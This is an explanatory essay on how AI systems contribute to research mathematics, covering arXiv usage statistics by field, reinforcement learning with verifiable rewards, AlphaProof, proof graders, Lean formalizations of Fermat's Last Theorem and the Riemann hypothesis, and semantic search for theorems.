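Mathematicians argued about similar questions long before language models existed. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Timothy Gowers distinguished mathematicians whose aim is to solve problems from those who solve problems to understand mathematics better. Most mathematicians do some of both, but fields differ in which aim they reward.

Gowers put graph theory near the problem-solving end. Anyone can grasp what a graph is, and a newcomer can start on a problem without reading much of the literature. The interesting problems tend to be open because established techniques don't easily apply to them. In algebraic number theory and much of geometry, progress more often comes from combining a wide range of existing results, so people have to learn a lot before they can contribute. Gowers was defending the problem solvers, whose work he thought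 others undervalued. He argued that combinatorics has unifying ideas too, though they are often general principles that nobody states as theorems. One is to try a random example when the best examples seem likely to be evenly spread out.

How much background a field requires doesn't clearly predict where AI will do well. A solver can start on a graph theory problem from little more than its statement, as in a competition. But a language model has read far more mathematics than any person, which should help in fields where problems are solved by combining existing results.

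In his memoir *Récoltes et Semailles*, Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, compared two ways of solving a problem to two ways of opening a nut. One can use a hammer and chisel, or soak the nut until the shell softens and opens under the pressure of a hand. He preferred soaking, which in mathematics meant developing a general theory until the problem became easy.

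The Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions of equations over finite number systems, show what building a general theory can achieve and where it can fall short. Grothendieck and his collaborators built a theory that accounted for all of them except the hardest. Pierre Deligne proved that one in the 1970s with a more targeted argument, which relied on the theory but got around the general conjectures that Grothendieck had hoped to prove first.

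Once Grothendieck's definitions are in place, many of his proofs become chains of small steps that look almost obvious. The steps are small because of the definitions, which took years to find. A solver who started with only the original problem would have had no such chain to follow.

### Where the results cluster

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used a language model to search all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 for statements about AI use. Of these, 1,712 reported that AI had made a substantive contribution, such as helping to construct a proof. The table gives the rates for ten of the 31 fields.

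| Field | Papers | With a substantive AI contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 40 | 13.1% |
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 397 | 11.7% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 135 | 8.0% |
| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 95 | 6.5% |
| Representation theory | 628 | 35 | 5.6% |
| Geometric topology | 569 | 31 | 5.4% |
| Category theory | 216 | 8 | 3.7% |
| Algebraic topology | 366 | 13 | 3.6% |
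| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 67 | 2.2% |
| Dynamical systems | 1,166 | 22 | 1.9% |

Combinatorics has one of the highest rates, as one would expect if AI did best at competition-like problems. But theory-heavy fields as a group match the average. Algebraic geometry, representation theory, category theory, algebraic topology, K-theory and quantum algebra together have 159 such papers out of 2,940, or 5.4 per cent, the same as the rate across all 31 fields. The lowest rates are in differential equations and dynamical systems, which few people would call the most theory-heavy fields.

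These figures measure the use of AI, not its success. Mathematicians in some fields may be more eager to try AI or more willing to admit using it, and a paper in algebraic geometry may have needed AI only for a combinatorial lemma. Old open problems are a more direct test, and combinatorics stands out more among them. Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest problems that authors reported solving with substantive help from AI. At least 23 are classed under combinatorics, sometimes along with another field, and only four under algebraic geometry.

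Companies' own lists of results are less informative about differences between fields. OpenAI's ten August results ranged from extremal combinatorics to group theory and operator algebras, but the company chose what to announce. Its October release covered almost every area of mathematics, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a summary suggesting that the results related to the Hodge and Birch conjectures, both central to theory-heavy mathematics, may be the most significant after the one on the Riemann hypothesis. However, The Free Press Journal lists the Hodge result among the exceptions to OpenAI's usual procedure. Outsiders cannot compare the model's success rates between fields without a list of the problems it failed to solve.

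Still, individual cases now show that AI systems can do some work in theory-heavy fields. Liu reports that Aletheia produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention in February 2026, and that Rethlas has obtained results in a branch of the geometric Langlands program. In August, Alpöge posted a 108-page construction, produced by Claude under his direction, that answers Heinz Hopf's 1947 question of whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Roughly, this means that consistent systems of complex coordinates can cover the sphere. A Lean version exists, and Liu writes that experts consider the construction plausible but are still examining it.

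An older example shows that a theory-heavy field can produce problems that can be answered without theory. Calabi–Yau manifolds are curved spaces studied in geometry and string theory. Calculating certain whole numbers that describe their shape is a laborious exercise for doctoral students. In 2017 Yang-Hui He wrote the data defining many of these spaces as grids of small numbers and trained a neural network on them as if they were images. The network's accuracy soon passed 90 percent, although it was not given any algebraic geometry. It could learn the task only because geometers had spent decades developing the theory and compiling examples with known answers.

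### Examples, general proofs and new concepts

The kind of argument a problem requires may matter more than its field. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, separates problems that need a single example, such as a counterexample, from problems that need a new theory. He argues that AI has succeeded mostly at finding examples, because the problem determines what kind of object to look for.

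The 2026 record only partly supports this. Jin and colleagues found 510 records of named problems that the authors described as fully resolved, 329 with a proof and 181 with a disproof. A disproof usually needs one counterexample, whereas a proof usually has to cover every case. (Conjectures that some object exists are an exception.) By the authors' accounts, then, AI has also contributed to many general proofs. The numbers are rough because nobody checked them independently. The 50 oldest "open" problems include the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem and Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, both proved decades ago.

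The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also covers infinitely many zeros, so no single example could have established it. AI systems can therefore do more than search for examples.

Gangloff's argument about new theories is stronger. His main example is Évariste Galois. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five, but some equations of that degree can be solved this way. Galois explained which ones by attaching to each equation a group, a collection of ways to rearrange its solutions, and showing that whether the equation can be solved this way depends on the group's structure. The problem divides into manageable steps once a solver has the concept of a group, but a solver who lacked it could work through many examples and never find the explanation.

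Gangloff thinks current models mostly recombine ideas they already have and so can't make this kind of move, but he admits this is a conjecture. Small signs against it include the unifying definition Pharos produced from Henry Bosch's suggestion.

Research can be broken into competition-style subproblems when the question is fixed, the necessary concepts exist, and a person or the system can find lemmas that are much easier than the theorem. These conditions hold for the lemmas in First Proof, much of the formalization of known proofs, and a growing number of open problems, including some in theory-heavy fields. Nobody has shown that research can be broken up this way when the first useful step depends on a concept that doesn't exist yet. The record is too short to show that AI systems can't do such research, because even people can take years to recognize an important new concept. Galois's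 main paper on equations, for example, wasn't published until 1846, 14 years after his death.

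## Is there enough checkable training data for research mathematics?

Much of language models' skill at solving posed problems comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores their attempts. The method suits contest problems well but is weaker for research, because every attempt at a very hard problem may fail, and no program can reliably score something like Galois's idea of attaching a group to an equation.

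### Learning from scored attempts

A widely used version of the method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In its simplest form, each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. Shao and colleagues used 64.
2. A program gives each attempt a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
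3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the above-average attempts and less likely to write the others.

The third step gives each attempt its group-relative advantage. If attempt i has score rᵢ, the formula is:

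Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

For example, if two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

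If an attempt succeeds with probability p, then K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds one time in ten and makes attempts in groups of 16, so nearly one group in five contains no success. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, a group of 64 attempts contains a success only 0.64 per cent of the time, so the update is almost always zero. The model would need an average of 157 groups, or about 10,000 attempts, to learn anything from the problem.

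Even then, the training signal is unreliable. A single success among 64 attempts has an advantage of 7.9, so training strongly reinforces every step in it, including those that didn't help. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows mathematically why updates based on so few successes are noisy.

Groups of attempts often provide no useful signal, even on fairly easy problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a training run on MATH, a collection of school-level contest problems, with eight attempts per problem. In 59 per cent of training steps, all the attempts in a group received the same score. This share rose from 54 per cent early in the run to 62 per cent late in the run, perhaps partly because the model began to solve the easier problems every time.

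One remedy is to give the model the beginning of a known solution and let it finish. The trainer can adjust how much of the solution to reveal until about half the attempts succeed. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model given 16 attempts at each problem in a hard set solved only about 35 per cent of the problems at least once, and this method made many of the others learnable. However, the method needs a known solution, which an open problem doesn't have.

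Scoring individual steps doesn't solve the problem either. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) examines two methods that judge a step by how often attempts succeed after taking it. If no attempt succeeds, these methods can't tell good steps from bad ones.

### Answers, formal proofs and learned graders

The score can come from several sources, which differ in how many problems they can supply, how reliable they are, and how much of mathematics they cover.

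| Source of the score | Supply | Reliability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a final answer with the known one | Large | Wrong reasoning can give a right answer | Problems whose answer is a number or formula |
| Checking a proof in Lean | Very large, if a model translates the problems | Almost never accepts a false proof, but the formal statement may be wrong | Mathematics that people can already state in Lean |
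| A grader trained on experts' marks | Limited by the experts' time | Misses some errors and reports others that don't exist | In principle, any written proof |
| A model that also grades its own proofs | Large, once models replace the experts | May repeat the same mistake in writing and grading | In principle, any written proof |

The supply of high-quality contest problems grows slowly. *MathNet* (Alshammari, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects 30,676 olympiad-level problems with expert solutions from the official booklets of 47 countries. The booklets cover about forty years, so they average fewer than 800 problems a year. Other collections are larger but mix in easier questions or solutions of uncertain quality.

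The grader's reliability matters more as problems get harder. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If the model solves a problem half the time, only about one in a thousand of the proofs that earn a reward is wrong. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, about ten in eleven are wrong, so training mostly teaches the model to write wrong proofs that the grader accepts. A grader that works well on contest problems could therefore be useless for training on research problems.

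Lean largely avoids this danger. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a scheme in which a model earns the full reward only if Lean accepts its whole proof. The statement being proved can still be wrong, because a model that translates problems into Lean can change their meaning. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists this among the remaining failures, along with vacuous statements, such as those that are true only because their assumptions contradict each other. A mistranslation can invalidate a claim to have solved an open problem, but it does less harm in training, because the model still gets practice from proving the wrong theorem.

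In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. They gathered 17,503 proof problems from the Art of Problem Solving website and had a model attempt them. Experts scored a sample of the proofs as 1 if the argument was complete, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The grader received more reward the closer its scores were to the experts'.

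The grader could still give a bad proof the right mark while citing flaws that did not exist, so the team trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the mark. The second grader's average score for these reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the first grader had been trained to raise that score.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them, and the assessment made up 24 per cent of its reward. A worthless proof could earn it 0.24 if it accurately explained what was wrong, but nothing if it called the proof perfect. This removes the incentive to bluff, as long as the grader can recognise a worthless proof.

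In the last two rounds of training, models replaced the experts entirely. The grader wrote many reports on each proof, and the proof got full marks if the second grader confirmed none of the flaws they identified. Shao and colleagues say that these marks agreed well with experts' judgement. Experts marked the finished system's contest proofs and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

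It is less clear that this would work for research. If every report misses the same error, the procedure labels a false proof as correct and trains the next grader to accept it. This is plausible, since twelve rounds of checking missed the error in Liu's draft about the Manin constant. Experts can catch such mistakes much more easily in short contest proofs than in long arguments about unfamiliar mathematics.

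### AlphaProof's training

AlphaProof shows how a developer can generate exercises when people have written too few. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated into Lean, and used them to train a translation model. The model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million formal statements by translating each one in many ways. Before the 2024 IMO, the model's first translation was correct for 60 per cent of a test set of 50 olympiad problems. The mistranslations still served as exercises, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them.

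AlphaProof first learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in mathlib, the community library of mathematics written in Lean. In the main phase, it searched for its own proofs and learned from the ones Lean accepted. It uses a penalty of one point per proof step, which favours short proofs, instead of the GRPO formula.

The vanishing signal affects this method too, since AlphaProof discards failed attempts instead of learning from them. A scheduling program therefore favours new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It gives low priority to problems that AlphaProof always or never solves, though it allows a longer search after each failure. This training phase used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one Google AI chip running for a day), while translating the problems used about 100,000.

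For the hardest problems, a copy of AlphaProof trains on the problem itself and on hundreds of thousands of variants stated in Lean. A language model writes these variants, which include simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions at the 2024 IMO took two to three days of this training.

The variants help because AlphaProof can solve some of them and learn from those solutions. If practice raised the chance of solving the original problem from 1 in 10,000 per attempt to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts would rise from 0.64 per cent to 47 per cent.

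Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry. It solved 43.7 per cent with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem and 58.3 per cent with 500 TPU-days of practice per problem, which is a thousand times as much computation. Practice added about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. Lengthening the search from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours had added about four points per tenfold increase. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from practice itself, although search might have stopped helping beyond 12 TPU-hours.

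With practice, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the number theory and algebra problems but only a fifth of the combinatorics problems. Translation also worked worst in combinatorics, with 33 per cent of test problems translated correctly. A lack of accurately translated exercises might explain part of AlphaProof's weakness in the subject. Even experts failed to translate one of the 2024 combinatorics problems within the first day.

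In a narrow field, developers can avoid translation. Trinh, Wu and He (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained the original AlphaGeometry on theorems that a program had generated. Chen and Jiang's *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of theorems at more than 100 million.

A shortage of exercises need not limit training, at least where people can already state the problems formally. It is uncertain whether practice on variants of a problem would work in research. Hubert and colleagues point out that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research keeps adding new ones. If solving a problem requires a concept the system lacks, the system could master every variant it can state and still be no closer to solving the original problem.

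### Definitions, partial results and changes of direction

All of these methods score a finished answer or proof. In the Grothendieck project, a program that scored improvements in the upper bound would have given the six failed ideas no credit, even though their shared failure prompted the decisive change of direction. Li and colleagues note that the value of intermediate work may not become clear until much later.

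A developer could instead reward whole projects that end in a theorem, but this would be expensive. The reasoning model in the Grothendieck project cost about $5,400 over 38 days. A group of 64 such projects would cost about $350,000 and provide only one comparison on one problem.

The comparison would also be crude, because when GRPO scores only the outcome, it gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt the same advantage. The reasoning model's calls used about 152 million tokens. If a model had made the change of direction itself, the few sentences describing it would have received no more credit than the routine calculations or the mistakes.

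Partial results are easier to score when progress has a natural measure, such as how tight a bound on a constant is. But the measure has to be reliable, unlike the numerical test behind the Grothendieck system's false record.

Good definitions are harder still, because their value depends on what other people later prove with them. A developer could train a model to predict which definitions experts will like, but that replaces a check with an opinion. (A later section looks at whether AI systems can judge which questions matter.)

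### Records of research in progress

Models can also learn to make such decisions without a score, by imitating records of people making them. These records are probably much rarer than finished proofs, because mathematicians seldom publish their notebooks, abandoned drafts or conversations at the blackboard. It is hard to say how much rarer, since plenty of this material may exist in private.

Finished papers may be a poor substitute for checkable training data. While developing the original DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues gave small models extra training on arXiv papers and found no notable improvement on their mathematics tests. One model's score on the MATH benchmark fell from 12.5 per cent to between 11 and 12 per cent. The tests were mostly school and contest problems, though, so training on papers could still help models with research mathematics.

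AI systems now produce records such as the Grothendieck system's session reports and Rethlas's notes on failed attempts. Developers could train later models on these, but they contain bad decisions as well as good ones. A model that imitated the first 17 Grothendieck sessions would learn to keep trying new schemes when it should stop. Somebody would have to pick out the good decisions, which again requires a way to score them.

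### From short problems to open ones

AI systems have solved open problems despite the shortage of checkable research-level training data. Training on short, checkable problems may have been enough, because small gains in the reliability of each step matter much more in long proofs. If training raises that reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the chance of getting a 20-step proof right rises from 82 to 98 per cent, while the chance for a 500-step proof rises from less than 1 to about 61 per cent. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model has practised the kinds of steps the long proof uses.

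Short problems can improve a model only up to a point, because problems that are too easy also give no signal. At a 98 per cent success rate, all eight attempts in a group are right 85 per cent of the time. Developers therefore need to keep supplying harder problems as the model improves.

Some experiments show that training on checkable problems also improves performance on nearby tasks. Reinforcement learning on about 144,000 English questions raised the 2024 DeepSeekMath model's score on a Chinese test from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent. AlphaProof also improved on undergraduate Putnam problems that its developers had kept out of training. But these tests still consist of short problems with known answers.

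The 2026 evidence on transfer to research is mixed. Extra training improved Liu's error-finding system, OSVerify, much more on Putnam solutions than on First Proof solutions. Kimi K3's olympiad skill didn't carry over to First Proof's October problems. GPT-6 Astra solved most of them by itself, but that ability may not have transferred from contests, since it is unclear whether OpenAI also trained it on the unsolved research problems the company had been collecting.

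This kind of training could explain why the Grothendieck system is weak at choosing a direction, because developers can reward correct arguments but mostly can't reward good choices of direction. However, people also find it hard to choose a direction, so the weakness may have little to do with the training data.

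## How much research mathematics do formal proof libraries cover?

Lean can check a proof only if every term in the theorem has a formal definition. Most of the definitions that people use come from the library mathlib. An undated count in the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems from 588 contributors. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, says the library is nearly two million lines long.

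In 2020, mathlib contained most of the material up to the second year of an undergraduate degree, Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future*. Christian Szegedy, then at Google, told him that people had formalized "way less than one-thousandth of one percent" of mathematics.

Mathlib has grown a great deal since then, but it still has large gaps in research subjects. In *FLT* (2026), a September post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard wrote that he was still adding fundamental objects from modern number theory. Work on differential equations is spread over separate projects. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) describes one that its author built on mathlib with help from ChatGPT and Claude, and cites others on subjects such as plasma physics.

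Mathlib has had schemes, the basic objects of algebraic geometry, for years, but stating the field's current questions requires far more than these. Ashvin Swaminathan of the company Axiom Math, which was promoting its own library, therefore exaggerates when he calls the field a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics (quoted in Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*).

### The layers under one definition

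Suppose a theorem begins "Let X be a perfectoid space". Peter Scholze introduced these spaces about fifteen years ago, and they helped win him a Fields Medal. If nobody has defined the term in Lean, the theorem produces an error before anyone can try to prove it. The definition rests on several layers, which are roughly as follows:

1. A ring is a system with addition and multiplication. A topological ring also has a notion of which elements are close together.
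2. In a Huber ring, closeness comes from divisibility. For example, two whole numbers might count as close if a high power of 5 divides their difference.
3. A perfectoid ring is a Huber ring with no gaps in which every element of bounded size is close to a pth power, for a fixed prime p.
4. A valuation measures the size of a ring's elements. The adic spectrum of a ring is a space whose points are valuations.
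5. A perfectoid space consists of adic spectra of perfectoid rings, glued together.

When Buzzard, Patrick Massot and Johan Commelin wrote the definition of a perfectoid space in Lean in 2019, they had to combine more than 3,000 other definitions with 30,000 connections between them, according to Hartnett. Even then, they could do little with it. Massot found it "a bit ridiculous" that Lean had perfectoid spaces but no complex analysis, and Buzzard called the project a gimmick.

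A shortcut is to assume that an object exists with the properties the theorem needs, but the theorem is vacuous if those properties contradict each other.

Olympiad problems rarely run into this difficulty. Erdős Problem 397, which was also nearly an exam question, needs only whole numbers, finite sets, products and binomial coefficients. (Elementary definitions don't always make translation easy, as AlphaProof's trouble with combinatorics showed.) Many famous research problems are also easy to state. One is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. But Andrew Wiles's proof depends on elliptic curves, modular forms and a lot of other theory, so a library that can state the theorem may still lack nearly everything needed to prove it.

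### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Formalization by hand is slow. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks, even when all the definitions are ready. People have still completed some large projects. Lean FRO (2026) lists van Doorn's formalization of Carleson's theorem and the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In the latter, Commelin's team confirmed a proof that Scholze himself had some doubts about, making minor corrections, without fully understanding it.

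Buzzard received £1 million over five years to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalized a complete proof in 11 days. The model followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument that covers prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier formalization by other mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes.

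Buzzard compiled the code and checked it with comparator, a program that confirms that a Lean project proves the theorem it is supposed to prove. The project has 13.4 million lines and took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib. He thinks the project adds essentially nothing to number theory, since experts already trusted the proof, but shows that AI systems can now formalize thousands of pages of literature from start to finish.

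TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that people gave only occasional high-level guidance and that the agents proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final version uses 29,500. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that the system also built on human work, relying on mathlib and adapting files from Buzzard's project.

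In November, Axiom announced a formalization of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. Mehta reports that the company's agents turned the project's 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. One person formalizing a page a week would need about 147 years.

| Library | Who wrote it | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
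| mathlib | 588 contributors, since 2017 | Nearly 2 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic's internal model | 13.4 million |
| Stacks Project | Axiom's agents | About 16 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | 17.4 million |

### Four checks on the Riemann hypothesis

Mathlib already contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge and Claude found their proof. The statement is that every complex zero s of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite but Lean has to give it some value.

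The proof needed 17 million further lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Nobody could read them all. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof on the basis of four checks:

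1. The statement is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted mathlib's version. This rules out a proof of something easier that merely has the same name.
2. The library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same export file, which contains the raw proof in a form that other programs can read. This rules out missing files and results that nobody else can reproduce.
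3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing the hypothesis and importing only mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. This rules out a changed definition hidden somewhere in the 175,187 files, which could make the final theorem look right but mean something else.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, its small proof-checking program, accepted the export, and so did several independent checkers. This makes it very unlikely that the proof exploits a bug in one of them. The export also can't run any code, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with these checks.

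The last check matters because Lean has had bugs. Mereja reports that in summer 2026 a bug briefly let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that these versions are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

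Andrew Sutherland published a record of his checks. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a rebuild on a computer with no network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte export. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof doesn't assume the hypothesis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that con-leche checked the proof in just over three minutes. As a further test of the formal statement, Sutherland checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

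The proof also covers a generalized hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out. The name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" can refer to much broader conjectures, so even here readers must check the exact statement.

### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the written proof and the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work differ in their intermediate steps. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but argue that it doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

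They illustrate the problem with an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean's check of this proof is not evidence that the original argument was correct.

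One mismatch between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's work is in how smooth a function has to be. To control m derivatives of a certain solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from, while the Lean version uses m + 5. The paper's estimate is stronger, and the Lean code doesn't establish it. The two arguments rely on different infinite sums, which suggests they are different proofs. The Lean version's estimate of the effect of pressure involves an extra quantity and can't easily be compared with the paper's.

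This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the paper's lemmas, but it doesn't refute the result. Anders Hansen himself thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate all mathematical prose faithfully, but that result is about every possible text, so it doesn't prevent experts from checking one particular theorem.

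A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, does concern the final statement. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists mathematically, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. Roughly, it shows that a sequence of approximations has a limit but doesn't establish enough about that limit. The official problem description explicitly excludes such a proof unless it also establishes further properties.

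If Woit is right, the code could be free of errors and still not prove what OpenAI claimed. Comparator can't settle this kind of argument unless people first agree on a formal statement. They had agreed on one for the Riemann hypothesis before the proof appeared, which is a large part of why the Lean community could certify the proof in a day.

### What coverage still limits

Gaps in mathlib no longer prevent the best-funded AI systems from proving deep theorems, because these systems can write the missing definitions and lemmas themselves. Coverage still matters for people with smaller budgets and for provers that can work only with existing definitions. It also affects how much of the output people can trust.

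Although Alpöge's library is slightly longer than Axiom's, its main result is easier to trust. The final theorem uses only mathlib's definitions, so people had to vet one short statement and could leave the remaining 17 million lines to the checkers. A mistaken definition in the middle of the proof wouldn't affect the result as long as the final theorem still followed. Axiom's library is supposed to provide definitions for others to use, so each one needs to match what algebraic geometers mean by it. Lean can't check this, so experts would have to review the definitions.

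Reusing separate libraries is also harder than reusing parts of mathlib. Two projects may define the same object differently, so theorems about one version don't apply to the other until somebody proves that the definitions agree. Projects also fix the versions of Lean and mathlib they use so that other people can compile them, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains. Combining two projects may therefore require updating one of them. Buzzard, quoted in TechRadar, said that machine-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. His evidence was that the Fermat proof has many layers, but these all belong to a single project.

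Mathlib doesn't appear to have incorporated any of the large machine-written libraries. If its 588 contributors divided the Fermat code among themselves, each would have about 23,000 lines to review. The main library of Metamath, an older proof system, did accept 23 proofs from GPT-f, an early language model, according to Jiang and colleagues. But those were shorter proofs of theorems already in the library, so they simplified it instead of adding millions of lines to maintain.

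For now, machine-written mathematics is accumulating alongside mathlib. Lean FRO's *About* describes Tau Ceti, a library launched in July 2026 that builds on mathlib. AI systems write its code and review each other's work, while people decide what it should cover. In August, Kim Morrison launched Palomar, a registry of mathematics verified in Lean. Buzzard is still submitting his number theory definitions to mathlib. He also plans a document that will let people explore the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because he doubts Anthropic will produce one.

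## Can systems trained on text use specialist literature and unwritten knowledge?

Formal libraries contain only a small part of mathematics. Most of the rest is in papers and books written in ordinary language, and some has never been written down. IMO contestants need little of this literature or unwritten knowledge. A researcher who doesn't know the literature can spend months proving a known theorem, and one who lacks a field's unwritten knowledge can spend months on an approach that specialists gave up years ago.

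### What using a published theorem involves

A useful theorem may be hard to find because its authors described it in other words. Erdős Problem 1089 is to estimate how many points in a space of many dimensions guarantee at least n different distances between them. In the plane, for example, the corners of a regular pentagon have only two distances between them (the side and the diagonal), but any six points have at least three. A remark in a 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answers the problem, but the paper is about "s-distance subsets", which are sets of points with only s different distances. The two questions are equivalent because one more point than the largest such set contains is enough to force another distance. Someone who searched for Erdős's wording could still easily miss the paper.

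The next task is to check the theorem's hypotheses, the conditions under which it holds. For example, a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 always has a maximum if the interval includes both ends. If the interval excludes 0, the function may have no maximum, since 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0. Research theorems have longer lists of conditions. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Re²Math*, describe a proof in algebra that needs a fact about Steinberg groups. The fact holds for a certain class of rings when a number ℓ is at least 4. A theorem that required ℓ to be at least 5 could be true and on the right subject but useless when ℓ is 4.

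The source can also be wrong. In one paper, Erdős misstated Problem 75 by leaving out a condition on the number of points in a graph, and Aletheia solved this faulty version. Feng and colleagues point out that Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two other papers, so comparing the three would have exposed the error.

### Searching by meaning

Ordinary search engines look for whole papers, although a researcher often needs a single lemma from the middle of one. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Matlas*, describe a search engine for individual mathematical statements. They built it in four steps:

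1. Software turned scanned pages into text, and a language model located each definition, lemma and theorem.
2. The model recorded which earlier statements each one depends on.
3. Starting with the statements that depend on nothing else, it rewrote each one to include the definitions it needs. A lemma that begins "Let X be as in Definition 2.3" then makes sense by itself.
4. Another model turned each statement into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions.

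Matlas turns a query into a vector too, and returns the statements with the smallest angle between their vectors and the query's.

In April 2026 Matlas held 8.07 million statements from 435,000 papers and 1,900 textbooks, and in November Liu put the number at 8.51 million. The papers come from 180 journals and go back to 1826, which helps with forgotten results. But Matlas doesn't cover theses or unpublished preprints, and peer review doesn't guarantee that a published statement is right. An early version helped an AI agent find a key technical result for an open conjecture, but Ju and colleagues don't report how often Matlas finds the right theorem.

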